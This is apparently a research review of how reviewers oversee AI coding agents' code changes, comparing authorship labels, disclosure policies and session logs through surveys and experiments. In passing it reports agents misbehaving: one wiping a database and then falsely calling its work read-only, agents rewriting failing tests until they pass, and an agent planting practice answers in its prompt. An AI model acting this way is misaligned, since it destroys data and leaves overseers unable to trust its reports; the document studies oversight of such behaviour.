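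A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, would extend signing to agents' conversations by giving them a common format. This would help an investigator who suspects that someone edited a log after an incident. In Wisp's case, however, the agent's false report would have been signed along with the command that wiped the database. A signature also can't reveal anything the recording software missed, so the investigator would still need a second source.

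### What projects have adopted

Treude and Baltes studied 50 documents from 31 organisations and individuals. Of these documents, 42 describe at least one of six mechanisms for coping with agents' changes. Only some of the mechanisms involve a new record.

| Mechanism | Documents | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Review by risk | 14 | Reviewers give riskier code more attention |
| Restriction | 13 | A project limits who may submit changes, or on what terms |
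| Session checkpoints | 9 | A tool saves the agent's session alongside the commit |
| Threads | 8 | People review and discuss the code in a conversation with an agent |
| Prompt requests | 6 | People review the instructions for the agent, before or instead of its code |
| Agent identity and scope | At least 5 | A team can tell which agent acted and what it was allowed to do |

Projects have most often responded by restricting contributions. Seven of the documents are policies already in force. Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for. Ladybird, a web browser, accepts code only from its maintainers. Rust, a programming language, requires contributors to disclose code from language models and arrange the change in advance. These projects have reduced the number of lines submitted instead of helping reviewers get through more.

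There were far fewer reports of people using the fuller records. Of the 11 documents that proposed replacing pull requests, only those about Zed described a replacement in use, and the users were Zed's own staff working on Delta. The kernel and LLVM had adopted the much thinner Assisted-by trailer when Treude and Baltes finished searching on 6 October, but the kernel's developers decided to drop it two days later.

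Vendors and maintainers also complained about different things. In all nine of their documents, maintainers raised the question of how contributors should behave, and in seven they asked who is responsible for a change. Complaints about lost prompts and decisions came mainly from vendors and appeared in every document by Zed and Entire, whose products store both. Since vendors wrote 22 of the 50 documents, the table probably reflects what companies are selling more than what most reviewers want.

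Propel, which sells review tools, proposed a record closer to what the payment reviewer needs. It would keep the diff and add structured information about the agent's goal, scope, constraints and permissions, and the evidence the reviewer should expect. For the retry function, the constraints could include "never charge a customer twice", and the expected evidence could be a test with a bank that does not recognise repeats. The reviewer would then notice that this test was missing, if whoever wrote the constraints had thought of the danger.

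## What do reviewers need to know before they approve a change?

The questions reviewers ask authors are a good guide to what a record should contain. Researchers catalogued these questions before AI agents wrote code, and more recently have studied how the list changes when an agent writes the code.

### Seven needs from before agents

Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues (2018), in *Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review*, sorted 900 discussion threads, 300 each from the open-source projects OpenStack, Android and Qt. Each thread opened with a reviewer's question about a change. The researchers grouped the questions by what the reviewer needed to find out:

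- Suitability of an alternative: whether a different solution would work, or work better.
- Correct understanding: whether the reviewer has read the change correctly.
- Rationale: why the project needs the change, or why the author wrote it this way.
- Code context: in what circumstances the code runs and how it fits with the rest of the program.
- Necessity: whether the author could simplify part of the change or leave it out.
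- Specialised expertise: who knows enough to solve a problem that the reviewer can see but not fix.
- Splittability: whether part of the change belongs in a separate one.

Questions about alternatives were by far the most common in all three projects, followed by questions about understanding and rationale. Questions about splitting a change were the least common, although the developers interviewed thought splitting was very important.

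Authors usually replied within about seven hours, and about 18% of threads got no reply. One OpenStack developer said that when a change is confusing, "you just ask him, and they are forced to answer you." With an agent's change there may be nobody to ask, so the record must already contain more of the answer.

The catalogue includes only questions that reviewers typed into Gerrit, the review tool these projects use. Developers at a software-quality firm told the researchers that they seldom needed to ask questions about understanding a change in the review itself, because they could walk over to the author's desk. Reviewers also don't ask about dangers that never occur to them. The counts therefore show what reviewers noticed they were missing, which may be less than they needed.

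### Four more for agents' changes

*Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) keeps these seven needs and adds four that recur in research on AI-written code. The first is verification evidence, which covers which checks ran and what they tested. The second is impact and completeness, which covers how the change affects other code and whether it does everything the task required. The third is agreement between the description and the code. The fourth is AI provenance, which covers which agent and model made the change and what instructions they were given. Only AI provenance has no counterpart in the older studies.

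Five of the eleven needs are harder to meet when an agent wrote the change, according to Estes and colleagues. Two, necessity and splittability, matter more because reviewers often reject agents' changes as unwanted or too large. Verification evidence is less reassuring because a change can pass its tests and still be wrong. Descriptions sometimes claim work that is missing from the code. Provenance is a new question. An agent's description is a poor source on all five because the agent is reporting on its own work.

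Estes and colleagues then rated how well a session log could meet each need. A log meets a need "directly" if it contains the information the reviewer wants, and "partly" if it contains signs that the reviewer has to interpret.

| Need | Answer in the log | What the log can show |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability of an alternative | Partly | Edits the agent tried and abandoned |
| Correct understanding | Partly | The agent's explanation of each edit it kept |
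| Rationale | Partly | The agent's stated reason for each edit it kept |
| Code context | Partly | Files it read but did not change, and search results it never opened |
| Necessity | Partly | Whether it saw a failure before its first edit |
| Specialised expertise | Not at all | Nothing |
| Splittability | Partly | Groups of edits that served separate goals |
| Verification evidence | Partly | Checks after the last edit, who wrote them, and whether the agent altered them between runs |
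| Impact and completeness | Partly | Whether it looked for other code that uses what it edited, and any requirements it never acted on |
| Agreement of description and code | Partly | Recorded actions to compare with the agent's final claims |
| AI provenance | Directly | The agent, the model and the task instructions |

How much the log helps depends on what the reviewer asks. It is very useful for verification because it can show that the agent rewrote a failing test until it passed, which is hard to learn from the diff. It is much less useful for questions about alternatives, the most common kind, because reviewers usually ask about an idea of their own, and the log helps only if the agent tried it. For rationale, the log records the reasons the agent gave, which may be wrong. Wisp's agent described its work as read-only just after wiping a database. Estes and colleagues propose extracting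 short summaries from logs, and they would therefore mark such passages as the agent's explanation.

Provenance is the only need that AI logs meet directly, and it is among the least useful for finding a defect. The ratings come from matching reviewers' needs to the contents of logs. Estes and colleagues have not yet tested with reviewers whether the information leads to better decisions.

### What reviewers say they require

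Reviewers may want all of this information and still approve changes without it. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matched questions about changes written by people and changes written mostly by AI. About 78% of the practitioners had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests.

About 65% of respondents initially trusted AI-written code less than code written by a person, 24% trusted both equally, and 11% trusted the AI's code more. When judging a person's change, 78% relied on that person's track record. For AI-written changes, 58% considered the expertise of whoever had prompted the AI, and only 32% considered the tool's reputation.

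Respondents also relied less on tests to decide that they had checked enough when AI wrote the change. For a person's change, 41% said that tests covering the risky behaviour most often convinced them, and 29% said that their own reasoning through all the critical cases did. For an AI-written change, 24% chose tests and 55% chose their own reasoning. But respondents were more likely to run or inspect the tests of AI-written changes (65%) than of people's (52%). Presumably they use tests to investigate a change without treating a pass as proof.

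Reasoning through the critical cases would be a sensible way to review the payment service's retry change, whose tests all pass but don't catch the double charge. But this takes time that many teams lack, and the reviewer has to know which cases are critical.

Rahman and colleagues then asked what respondents would do about a part of a change that was probably fine but that they could not verify in time. The share who would block approval until somebody settled the matter rose from 19.4% for a person's change to 43.9% for an AI-written one, while the share who would approve it and note the doubt fell from 19.8% to 5.5%. Reviewers can be this cautious only if they know that something is uncertain. The description of the retry change leaves out the agent's assumption about the bank, so a reviewer who would have blocked the change may see no reason to.

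Most technical reasons for pausing a review were about equally common for human-written and AI-written changes. For example, 48% of respondents would pause over weak or missing tests in a human-written change, and 47% would in an AI-written one. Unclear ownership would make 14.6% pause on a human-written change and 29.3% on an AI-written one. Respondents seemed to want a person to vouch for an AI-written change, not just be named as its owner. The share who wanted a statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change" rose from 16% for human-written changes to 34% for AI-written ones, while the share who wanted a named maintenance owner stayed at about 13%.

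For AI-written changes, the most popular item to receive up front was still a clear statement of intent and constraints (48%). Next came a minimal way to reproduce the problem or a test written before the code (38%), and a summary of which parts AI had generated and which a person had edited (36%). For the retry change, the statement of constraints could include the rule that no customer may pay twice, so the payment reviewer could check the code against it.

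### When reviewers will spend the effort

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses the same survey to examine what makes reviewers start reviewing an AI-written change. Two-thirds wanted the automated tests to pass first, 57% wanted a clear description or statement of intent, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19% applied the same criteria regardless of who wrote the change. The most common reason to postpone or skip a review was a vague or generic AI-written description (65%), followed by missing tests and very large changes that the author had not broken down (51% each).

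The retry change would pass most of these checks. It has 200 lines, a description of its purpose, new tests and a clean test run. Such checks save reviewers time by filtering out careless submissions, but a tidy change can still contain a dangerous assumption. Rahman and colleagues use "reviewability debt" to mean the work that falls to reviewers when a change looks complete but its intent, scope, checks or ownership remain unresolved.

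Respondents said they would ask more about risky code. If all tests passed, 74% would probably accept a low-risk AI-written cleanup without further explanation. Only 11% would do the same for AI-written concurrent or asynchronous code, in which operations overlap or the program continues while it waits for a reply, and 12% would for such code written by a person. Retry logic is often concurrent or asynchronous, so most respondents would presumably want an explanation of the payment change, whoever wrote it.

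The gap between human and AI authors was largest for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. Without more explanation, 52% would accept a person's refactoring and 20% would accept an AI's. Tests may not show whether behaviour has stayed the same, so the reviewer has to rely more on the author's word.

When asked what rule they would change, a third of the 171 respondents with usable answers wanted evidence suited to the type of change, such as a rollback note for a database change. For the retry function, the equivalent would be proof of how the bank handles repeated requests.

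### Do reviewers do what they say?

The survey relied on self-reports, and respondents may have overstated how careful they are. Each question about people's changes came just before the matching question about AI changes, on the same page, which invited respondents to contrast the two. The AI version of the question about accepting changes without explanation also put more stress on human explanation, so the gaps on that question are probably too large. Respondents chose to take part, many after an invitation sent to reviewers of well-known open-source projects, so people with strong views about AI-written code may have been more likely to answer.

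GitHub activity only weakly supports the claim of stricter review. In the repositories that Duma and colleagues compared, people visibly took part in reviewing agents' changes about as often as they did for changes made by people. Those who took part wrote an average of 1.4 comments on an agent's change and 2.4 on a person's, not counting instructions to agents and automated tools.

Fewer comments could mean less careful review. But respondents in Rahman's survey also said that with AI-written changes they prioritized writing feedback less and running the code more, which leaves no comment. The GitHub counts fit both explanations. An experiment that shows reviewers the same code under different labels can separate the effect of authorship from differences in the code.

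### The payment reviewer's questions

The table below applies the eleven needs to the retry change. The log column follows the ratings by Estes and colleagues, and the other columns rate the diff, the description and the "Assisted-by" trailer by the same standard.

| Need | The reviewer's question | Diff | Description | Trailer | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative | Could the function ask the bank about the first charge before sending another? | No | No | No | Partly |
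| Understanding | Do the five attempts include the original request? | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Rationale | Why five attempts? | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Code context | What does the bank do with a repeated request? | No | No | No | Partly |
| Necessity | Were payments failing with three attempts? | No | No | No | Partly |
| Expertise | Who knows the bank's system well enough to confirm this? | No | No | No | No |
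| Splittability | Could the longer waits go in without the extra attempts? | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Verification | Did any test imitate a bank that charges twice? | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Impact | Which other parts of the service use this function? | No | No | No | Partly |
| Agreement | Does the code do everything the description lists? | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| AI provenance | Which agent wrote this, and on what instructions? | No | No | Partly | Yes |

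The trailer helps answer only one of the eleven questions, and only by naming the agent. The log has information on ten, but it is 30,000 words long and would take about two hours to read. Even after reading it, a reviewer would not know whether a customer could pay twice, because the log shows only that the agent assumed the bank ignores repeated requests and never checked. The reviewer would have to consult the bank's documentation or ask a colleague who knows the bank's system, and no record in the table identifies that colleague.

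## Does a label saying that AI wrote the change improve review?

An authorship label leaves almost all of the payment reviewer's questions unanswered, but it could still help by making the reviewer more careful. There is little evidence that it does. In one small experiment, people who knew that AI had written the code repaired more of its bugs. A much larger experiment found no clear effect on whether developers accepted correct or incorrect edits. Other experiments measured how long people looked at code, or whose work they preferred, which doesn't show whether they caught more errors.

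### Catching and repairing errors

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 participants, most of them students, three small Java programs containing faulty code written by GitHub's Copilot. Participants had 20 minutes to check and repair each program. The researchers told half of them that Copilot had written the code and told the other half nothing. Eleven of the 14 who weren't told said afterwards that they hadn't realised AI was involved.

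The informed group repaired 57.7% of the bugs and the uninformed group 44.6%. The informed group did better on eight of the twelve bugs, equally well on three and worse on one. Its members also reported more effort, and an eye tracker showed that they looked closely at the screen for about 254 seconds per task, compared with 207 for the uninformed group. They seem to have done better because they worked harder.

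This is the best evidence in favour of labels, but it is weak. The difference in repairs was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042), and it was one of many comparisons between two groups of 14. Participants also knew they were supposed to look for bugs. Some of the bugs were obvious, such as code that gave a lion feathers, whereas the agent's assumption that the bank ignores repeated requests looks reasonable.

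Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, tested a task closer to a reviewer's actual decision. Their 385 participants reviewed a change and decided whether to accept a proposed edit to it, much as GitHub users can accept a suggestion with one click. The study varied whether the code was simple or complex, whether the edit was correct, and whether a label attributed it to a person or to AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on participants' decisions, but complexity did, with participants accepting incorrect edits more often when the code was complex.

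The experiment could have missed a small effect, so it doesn't prove that labels do nothing. But it had almost 14 times as many participants as Tang's and measured whether they made the right decision. A team that wants fewer bad approvals would probably gain more from simpler changes than from labels.

### Looking longer

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, used an eye tracker to follow the gaze of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. The code came from versions of open-source projects that predate ChatGPT and Copilot, so people had written all of it. The researchers labelled some sections as the work of CodeForgeAI, a fictional tool. Each section carried the label for some participants and not for others, which separates the effect of the label from the quality of the code.

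Participants looked at labelled code for longer, especially when it was complex. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, to the time spent on one 25-line section, but made little difference for very short sections. It did not change how far their eyes jumped between stops, which indicates whether someone is reading closely or skimming. Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but the eye-tracking data showed only that they had taken more time.

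Nobody knows whether the extra time helped, because the researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure how many the participants found. The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review. Some treated it as documentation and others as a requirement to check the code against. Part of the extra time may therefore have come from comparing the code with the prompt rather than from suspicion of AI. In the payment example, that comparison would not reveal the problem, because the engineer asked the agent only to handle slow replies better.

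Twelve of the 32 people also said they applied different criteria to labelled code. Those who trusted AI more tended to expect sound logic and checked style and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. The second group would be more likely to ask what happens when the bank receives the same request twice.

### Preferring a person's work

*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that recruited 125 people. The analysis covers the 93 who gave valid responses, 79 master's students and 14 professionals. Participants studied four real security flaws in Java projects. For each flaw, they picked the better of two patches, one written by GPT-4o and the other by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers then told them which patch came from a language model, falsely said that a person had written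 the other, and let them choose again.

Participants switched patches in 17% of cases after hearing that AI had written the one they chose, and in 6% after hearing that a person had. Iannone and colleagues caution that some may have switched because they had a second look. Everyone had one, so it cannot explain the gap by itself, although hearing "AI" may have made people look harder. The statistical test treated the 372 decisions as independent even though each participant made four, so the result looks more certain than it is.

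The gap came entirely from the students. Professionals switched in two of 28 cases (7%) under each label, which is too few switches to show that experience protects people from this bias. Both patches passed their tests, and the researchers had checked by hand that both could fix the flaw, so switching was never a mistake. The experiment therefore measured preference, not the ability to spot a bad patch.

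This preference may fade as people get used to AI. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review four code snippets each. The commit message said whether the author had used AI, and the page showed either a junior or a senior job title for the author. Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on how participants rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they wrote. But participants rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when the author had a junior title.

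Of these engineers, 97.8% used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. The lower ratings came from reviewers who had not adopted AI. The Microsoft experiment did not check whether each participant had noticed the label, although feedback on labelled code mentioned AI more often. The label also described a person who had used AI as a tool, so reviewers might react differently to a change that an agent wrote alone.

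### Why the results differ

The experiments measured different things:

| Study | Participants | Outcome | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 28, mostly students | Bugs repaired | 57.7% instead of 44.6% |
| Singh and colleagues | 385 | Correct and incorrect edits accepted | None statistically supported |
| Khojah and colleagues | 32 practitioners | Time spent looking at code | Up to 60% longer |
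| Iannone and colleagues | 79 students, 14 professionals | Switching to the other patch | 17% instead of 6% |
| Butler and colleagues | 447 engineers | Ratings of code and author | None detected |

A reviewer can look at code for longer and still miss the fault, or reject an AI's patch in favor of a human one that is no better. Only Tang and Singh reported outcomes that could be right or wrong, and their tasks also differed. Extra effort is more likely to help in 20 minutes of debugging than in a single decision to accept or reject an edit.

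Tang's participants also received true information about a tool that made distinctive errors. A label is more useful when AI's mistakes differ from people's, because the reviewer then knows what to look for. LeadDev's *AI code is correct and still costs you more* (2026) describes research on 3.52 million changes at an unnamed technology company, where AI-written C++ contained nearly twice as many loops and 30% to 40% fewer calls to standard libraries. But engineers were less likely to undo it after release. At that company, a label might reasonably prompt a reviewer to check for slow code, but it would be a poor guide to which changes contain serious errors.

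### How much a label tells the reader

A label also tells reviewers less as AI authorship becomes normal. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a share *p* of changes carries the label, and everybody labels honestly, the average information per change is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Share of changes with the label | Information per change |
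|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 67% | 0.92 bits |
| 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | 0.08 bits |

At the company in LeadDev's article, AI had written more than two-thirds of the submitted lines whose origin was known by March 2026. If two-thirds of changes had an AI label, the label would still provide most of a bit of information per change on average, but this amount falls steeply as the share nears 100%. When 99% of changes have the label, seeing it provides only 0.014 bits. A missing label provides 6.6 bits, but only one change in a hundred lacks it. By then it would make more sense to label the work that people wrote themselves.

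These figures describe what a reader learns about the author, not about whether the code is wrong. Suppose agents write half of all changes, and 12% of their changes contain a serious fault, compared with 8% of people's. Without a label, the reviewer should expect a serious fault in 10% of changes. With a label, the estimate becomes 12% for an agent's change and 8% for a person's. The label gives one bit of information about authorship but only about 0.003 bits about whether the change has a serious fault.

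A more detailed record can restore some of the lost information. On a hypothetical team, people write 1% of changes unaided, and agents write 50% that nobody checks before review, 30% that a person reads in full, and 19% that a person partly rewrites. A record with these four categories carries about 1.5 bits of information per change, compared with 0.08 for a plain AI label. It also separates changes by how much a person was involved, which plausibly affects their risk, though no experiment has yet tested whether reviewers make better decisions with it.

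A record would be even more useful if it listed what the person checked. For the retry change, it might show that the agent wrote all 200 lines, the engineer read the diff and ran the tests, and nobody confirmed how the bank treats a repeated request. Line-level attribution can supply the first fact automatically. The others depend on the engineer's honesty and on someone having noticed that the bank's behaviour was an assumption.

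### Should projects require disclosure?

Even if labels don't help reviewers find errors, projects may want them for other reasons, such as investigating problems later. If the payment company discovers that one version of its agent often assumes that banks ignore repeated requests, it can search for every change that version made. The label has to name the agent and its version, because a search for "Assisted-by: LLM" would soon return nearly every change.

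Another reason is accountability. A label can prompt a project's maintainers to ask who has checked the agent's work, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) advises teams to assign responsibility only where there is control. By that standard, the engineer who set the task can be held responsible for the retry change only if they had a real chance to examine and correct it.

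Disclosure rules can also establish a norm that contributors are open about their tools. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examined 281 AI policies from popular open-source projects. Among the policies that say where to disclose AI use, 64.7% name the pull request description and 26.7% name the commit message. Disclosure in the pull request description suits reviewers better than people who maintain the code later.

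Some evidence suggests that policies change behaviour. Rahman and colleagues cite research that associates adopting a policy with more disclosure of AI use and more extensive interaction during review. The policy may not be the cause, because projects could be adopting rules just when AI-written submissions start to cause arguments. Longer discussions also don't necessarily catch more defects.

The main argument against disclosure is that it can be unfair to honest contributors. The students in Iannone's experiment abandoned patches they had just judged better. AI reviewers may have a similar bias. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), every language model tested rated research papers lower, by between 0.22 and 4.12 points on a scale from 0 to 10, when the papers carried a statement that AI was the author. Disclosing AI help with the writing, code or research did not significantly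 lower the ratings. The study covered papers rather than pull requests, but it may be relevant to code because agents now review many code changes without human involvement.

Contributors who fear a penalty have a reason to hide their use of AI, as some Linux developers did. The policies can add to this fear. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* counted 188 measures against low-quality AI submissions. Almost half involved aggressively closing pull requests, and another fifth involved banning or blocking users. If honest contributors label their work and careless ones don't, reviewers will suspect the wrong people.

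Labels can also waste reviewers' time. At Cohen's pace of 300 lines an hour, the retry change takes 40 minutes to read. If a label made the whole review 60% longer, as it did for one section in Khojah's experiment, the review would take 64 minutes. The extra 24 minutes would be worthwhile if they exposed the double charge, but otherwise they would only leave another change unread. Once nearly every change has a label, reviewers can't spend extra time on each one, and they may stop noticing the labels.

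A project could avoid some of these problems by storing the label with the commit but hiding it until the reviewer has made a decision. Investigators and auditors would still have the record, and the reviewer would judge the code without knowing whether AI wrote it. Butler and colleagues similarly ask which details about the author, such as job title, review tools should show at all. But hiding the label would also remove whatever benefit Tang's participants got from knowing the code's origin, and maintainers who use the label to decide how to review a patch could no longer do so.

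## Do reviewers find more errors when they can see the agent's full log?

A session log can reveal a particular mistake, while a label gives a reviewer only a general reason for caution. AI reviewers find somewhat more problems when they can open the log of the agent that wrote the code, and still more when they get a well-chosen part of it. Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether the same is true of human code reviewers. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people checked a web-browsing agent's answers or answered questions about a log. Better displays often helped them look things up, but a display designed for checking answers did not help them catch more wrong answers.

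### What a log adds to a diff

A diff shows only the code the agent kept. The log also includes abandoned attempts, earlier test failures and the assumptions the agent wrote down, any of which can help a reviewer decide where to look.

*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from cattrs, a Python library that turns plain data into typed objects. Developers can register a "hook", their own function for building objects of a certain type. An agent had to add a mode that keeps the valid fields of a record when others fail to convert. Early in its run, it wrote that it would build this mode separately but still call the registered hooks. An AI reviewer with access to the log tested that claim by registering a hook that always returned 999 and then converting the text "1". The old code returned 999 and the new code returned 1, so the new mode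 was ignoring the hook. Since 1 looks like a correct result, a reviewer who hadn't read the agent's remark would have had less reason to run this test.

A failed test can be just as useful. In another run, on the web framework FastAPI, an agent's code failed a test that checked which of several nested settings takes priority. The agent fixed the code, and all 11 tests in its targeted set passed. The repair prompted an AI reviewer to try another nested arrangement, and the reviewer found that the code treated an unspecified setting as if it had been explicitly switched off.

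*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) uses a method that can test this link between an agent's reasoning and the defects in its code. Two researchers take a failed run, write an edit that makes the code pass its tests, and trace each defect to false claims in the log. They then replay the run to just before the agent submitted its work, correct the false claim, and ask the agent to revise. If the revised code passes, the claim probably caused the defect, and a reviewer could have found the defect by doubting the claim.

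But these clues sit among long command outputs, code that the agent later replaced, and false statements. In the payment example, one assumption appears more than halfway through 30,000 words. A log is also little help with a danger the agent never considered. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to make Django, another web framework, reject any value other than true or false in one kind of query. The agent added a check in the right place and wrote a test for it, but the number 1 still got through because Python treats it as equal to true. An AI reviewer with the full log could not decide whether to accept the change.

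### People checking a web agent's answers

The closest human evidence comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm, using Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. Participants had to decide whether an agent's result was right while they could see a record of its steps. This is similar to a code reviewer's job, though they weren't reviewing code.

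In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once and followed its work through a list of steps, summaries and screenshots. The final result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from an annual aquarium pass. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent estimated the youth price because it couldn't find it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

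The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, although the aquarium has separate prices for residents. Only two of the twelve participants noticed, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. As with the bank in the payment example, the agent chose a plausible default and carried on.

Nine participants complained that the text, plans or screenshots were long, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful steps. The record could also mislead them. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the browser showed that the agent had added only two.

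For the second study, the researchers prepared three shorter presentations by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A "citation" version explained the answer in prose, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed what a correct answer had to satisfy, whether the agent had met each requirement, and what it had assumed. Participants recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. Each presentation came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. Participants spent nearly nine minutes per answer with the specification, compared with about six and a half with the others.

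Participants' explanations of their mistakes are perhaps more informative than the percentages. Half said they had accepted a wrong answer at least once because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A reviewer could easily make the same mistake with the payment log, in which an agent reads the right files, edits the right function and runs its tests.

The third study compared the ordinary step list with a new display that combined the specification with links into the log. Each participant judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary list and 77% with the new display, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The averages in the paper imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The gain came entirely from two correct answers that participants rejected with the ordinary list.

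The new display did seem to save time. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with it and 271 with the ordinary list, though with so few people this too is uncertain. Participants also became more confident, especially when they were mistaken. On a seven-point scale, their average confidence in wrong answers they had accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8, a difference of 0.85 standard deviations (Hedges' g). Their confidence in right answers they had accepted was 5.1 with the ordinary list and 4.7 with the new display, so confidence no longer indicated whether an accepted answer was right.

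One likely reason is that the display put a green tick beside every requirement the agent reported as met, even if the report was false. A similar display for the payment change might put a tick next to "retries are safe". The study may also understate how much a good display can help, because participants could use the browser freely and many did the task themselves, which would have narrowed any difference.

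### Displays that make a log easier to search

Other experiments asked people questions about what an agent had done and compared an ordinary log with a purpose-built display:

| Display | Participants | Score with ordinary log | Score with new display | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeTrace | 20 | 76% | 95% | 44 seconds per question instead of 100 |
| AgentGUI | 8 | 80% | 93% | 90 seconds per question instead of 145 |
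| AgentStepper | 12 | 64% | 67% | Up to 25 minutes for 14 questions |

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a diagram with failed steps in red. Participants answered ten multiple-choice questions about extracts from real coding sessions, five using the diagram and five using the log as the coding tool normally prints it. The questions asked what the agent had done, where an error had occurred or what had caused it. The diagram led to two improvements, both statistically significant.

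AgentGUI shows an agent's reasoning, tool calls and results separately, along with a timeline and a list of files. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) gave participants a quiz that required them to look up facts about agents that were training an image classifier or improving a prompt. The researchers told participants where in each display to find the information, so the quiz measured how fast they could look things up more than how well they could investigate.

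*AgentStepper* (2026), whose display lets people step through a run as they would in a debugger, found almost no difference in understanding. Twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates, six with each display, answered open questions about an agent that had got stuck repeating the same edit. The median scores were 64% and 67%, and people who knew more about agents generally did better. The questions covered a whole run and needed written answers, which may be why the display helped less than in the VibeTrace study. Two groups of six are also too small to detect anything smaller than a large effect.

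*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) reports bigger gains from a written report that classifies a failure, explains it and recommends a fix. Ten people with technical jobs identified the cause with 42% accuracy from the raw log, 68% when they also had a general chatbot's explanation, and 89% with the report. Each person saw only one failure in each format, and Joshi built the system and ran the study alone, so these figures need replication.

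In all four studies, people had a specific question or knew that something had gone wrong, like an investigator after an outage or a maintainer who wants to know why the retry function makes five attempts. The payment reviewer, by contrast, has a change that looks fine and has to think of the question. In one of the runs that Zhao and colleagues used, the agent had written the answers to its practice questions into its prompt, so it scored 100% on those questions and 42% on the real test. A reviewer should notice this sort of thing unprompted, but the experiment counted correct answers to set questions, so it doesn't show how many people would have.

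### AI reviewers with the full log

Luo and colleagues tested whether logs help AI reviewers find problems in code. They had three AI models attempt 113 programming tasks, which produced 339 implementations, each with its log. A model then compared each implementation with the task's reference solution to identify its problems, and wrote a total of 882 review comments about the differences. They had first tested this method on 100 pull requests by people, where it recovered about 81% of the 126 comments made by human reviewers.

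The reviewer was always GPT-5.6 Sol, running in two different coding tools. It could inspect the repository and run code but never saw the reference solution. The main measure was recall, the share of the 882 reference comments whose concern the reviewer also raised.

Average recall rose from 23.03% when the reviewer had the diff and the repository to 25.87% when the reviewer could also open the full log. It rose in four of the six combinations of coding model and review tool, and fell slightly in the other two, where GPT-5.6 Sol itself wrote the code.

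The reviewers had access to the whole log but opened only about 10% of its text. For the payment change that would be some 3,000 words out of 30,000, which might or might not include the assumption about the bank. Luo and colleagues therefore tried four other ways of presenting or using the log:

- "Messages" keeps everything the user and the agent wrote, in order, and leaves out the commands and their output.
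- With "self-selected signals", the reviewer gets the full log and, before looking at the code, lists the task's requirements and picks out whatever evidence it considers useful.
- The "evidence-linked map" turns the log into facts and questions before anyone looks at the code, and each item cites the step it came from. A priority question also names a place in the code, a case that might break it and a way to check. The reviewer may run up to ten such checks, and a separate pass looks for problems starting from the code.
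- In "adversarial scrutiny", the reviewer examines the code first and then uses the log to challenge its own conclusions.

The costs and times below are medians per review, with the range across the six combinations. The third column covers only the 51 reference comments that explain why an implementation failed its task's official tests.

| What the reviewer used | Recall, all comments | Recall, comments explaining a failure | Cost | Minutes |
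|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff only | 23.03% | 22.90% | $0.36–0.56 | 1.85–2.42 |
| Messages | 29.03% | 30.81% | $0.45–0.60 | 1.88–2.90 |
| Self-selected signals | 27.83% | 31.65% | $0.60–0.91 | 2.23–3.38 |
| Evidence-linked map | 30.35% | 40.40% | $1.13–2.06 | 3.22–7.12 |
| Adversarial scrutiny | 27.08% | 32.49% | $0.71–1.06 | 2.57–4.05 |

All four did better on average than making the full log available. Reviews using the map found the most defects, particularly those that made the code fail, but cost roughly two to four times as much as reviews of the diff alone. The messages provided most of the overall gain for little extra money. When the researchers repeated one of the six combinations three times, the map and the messages tied at 36.71%. A team on a limited budget could reasonably use the messages for ordinary changes and pay for the map where a mistake would be expensive, as in the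 payment service.

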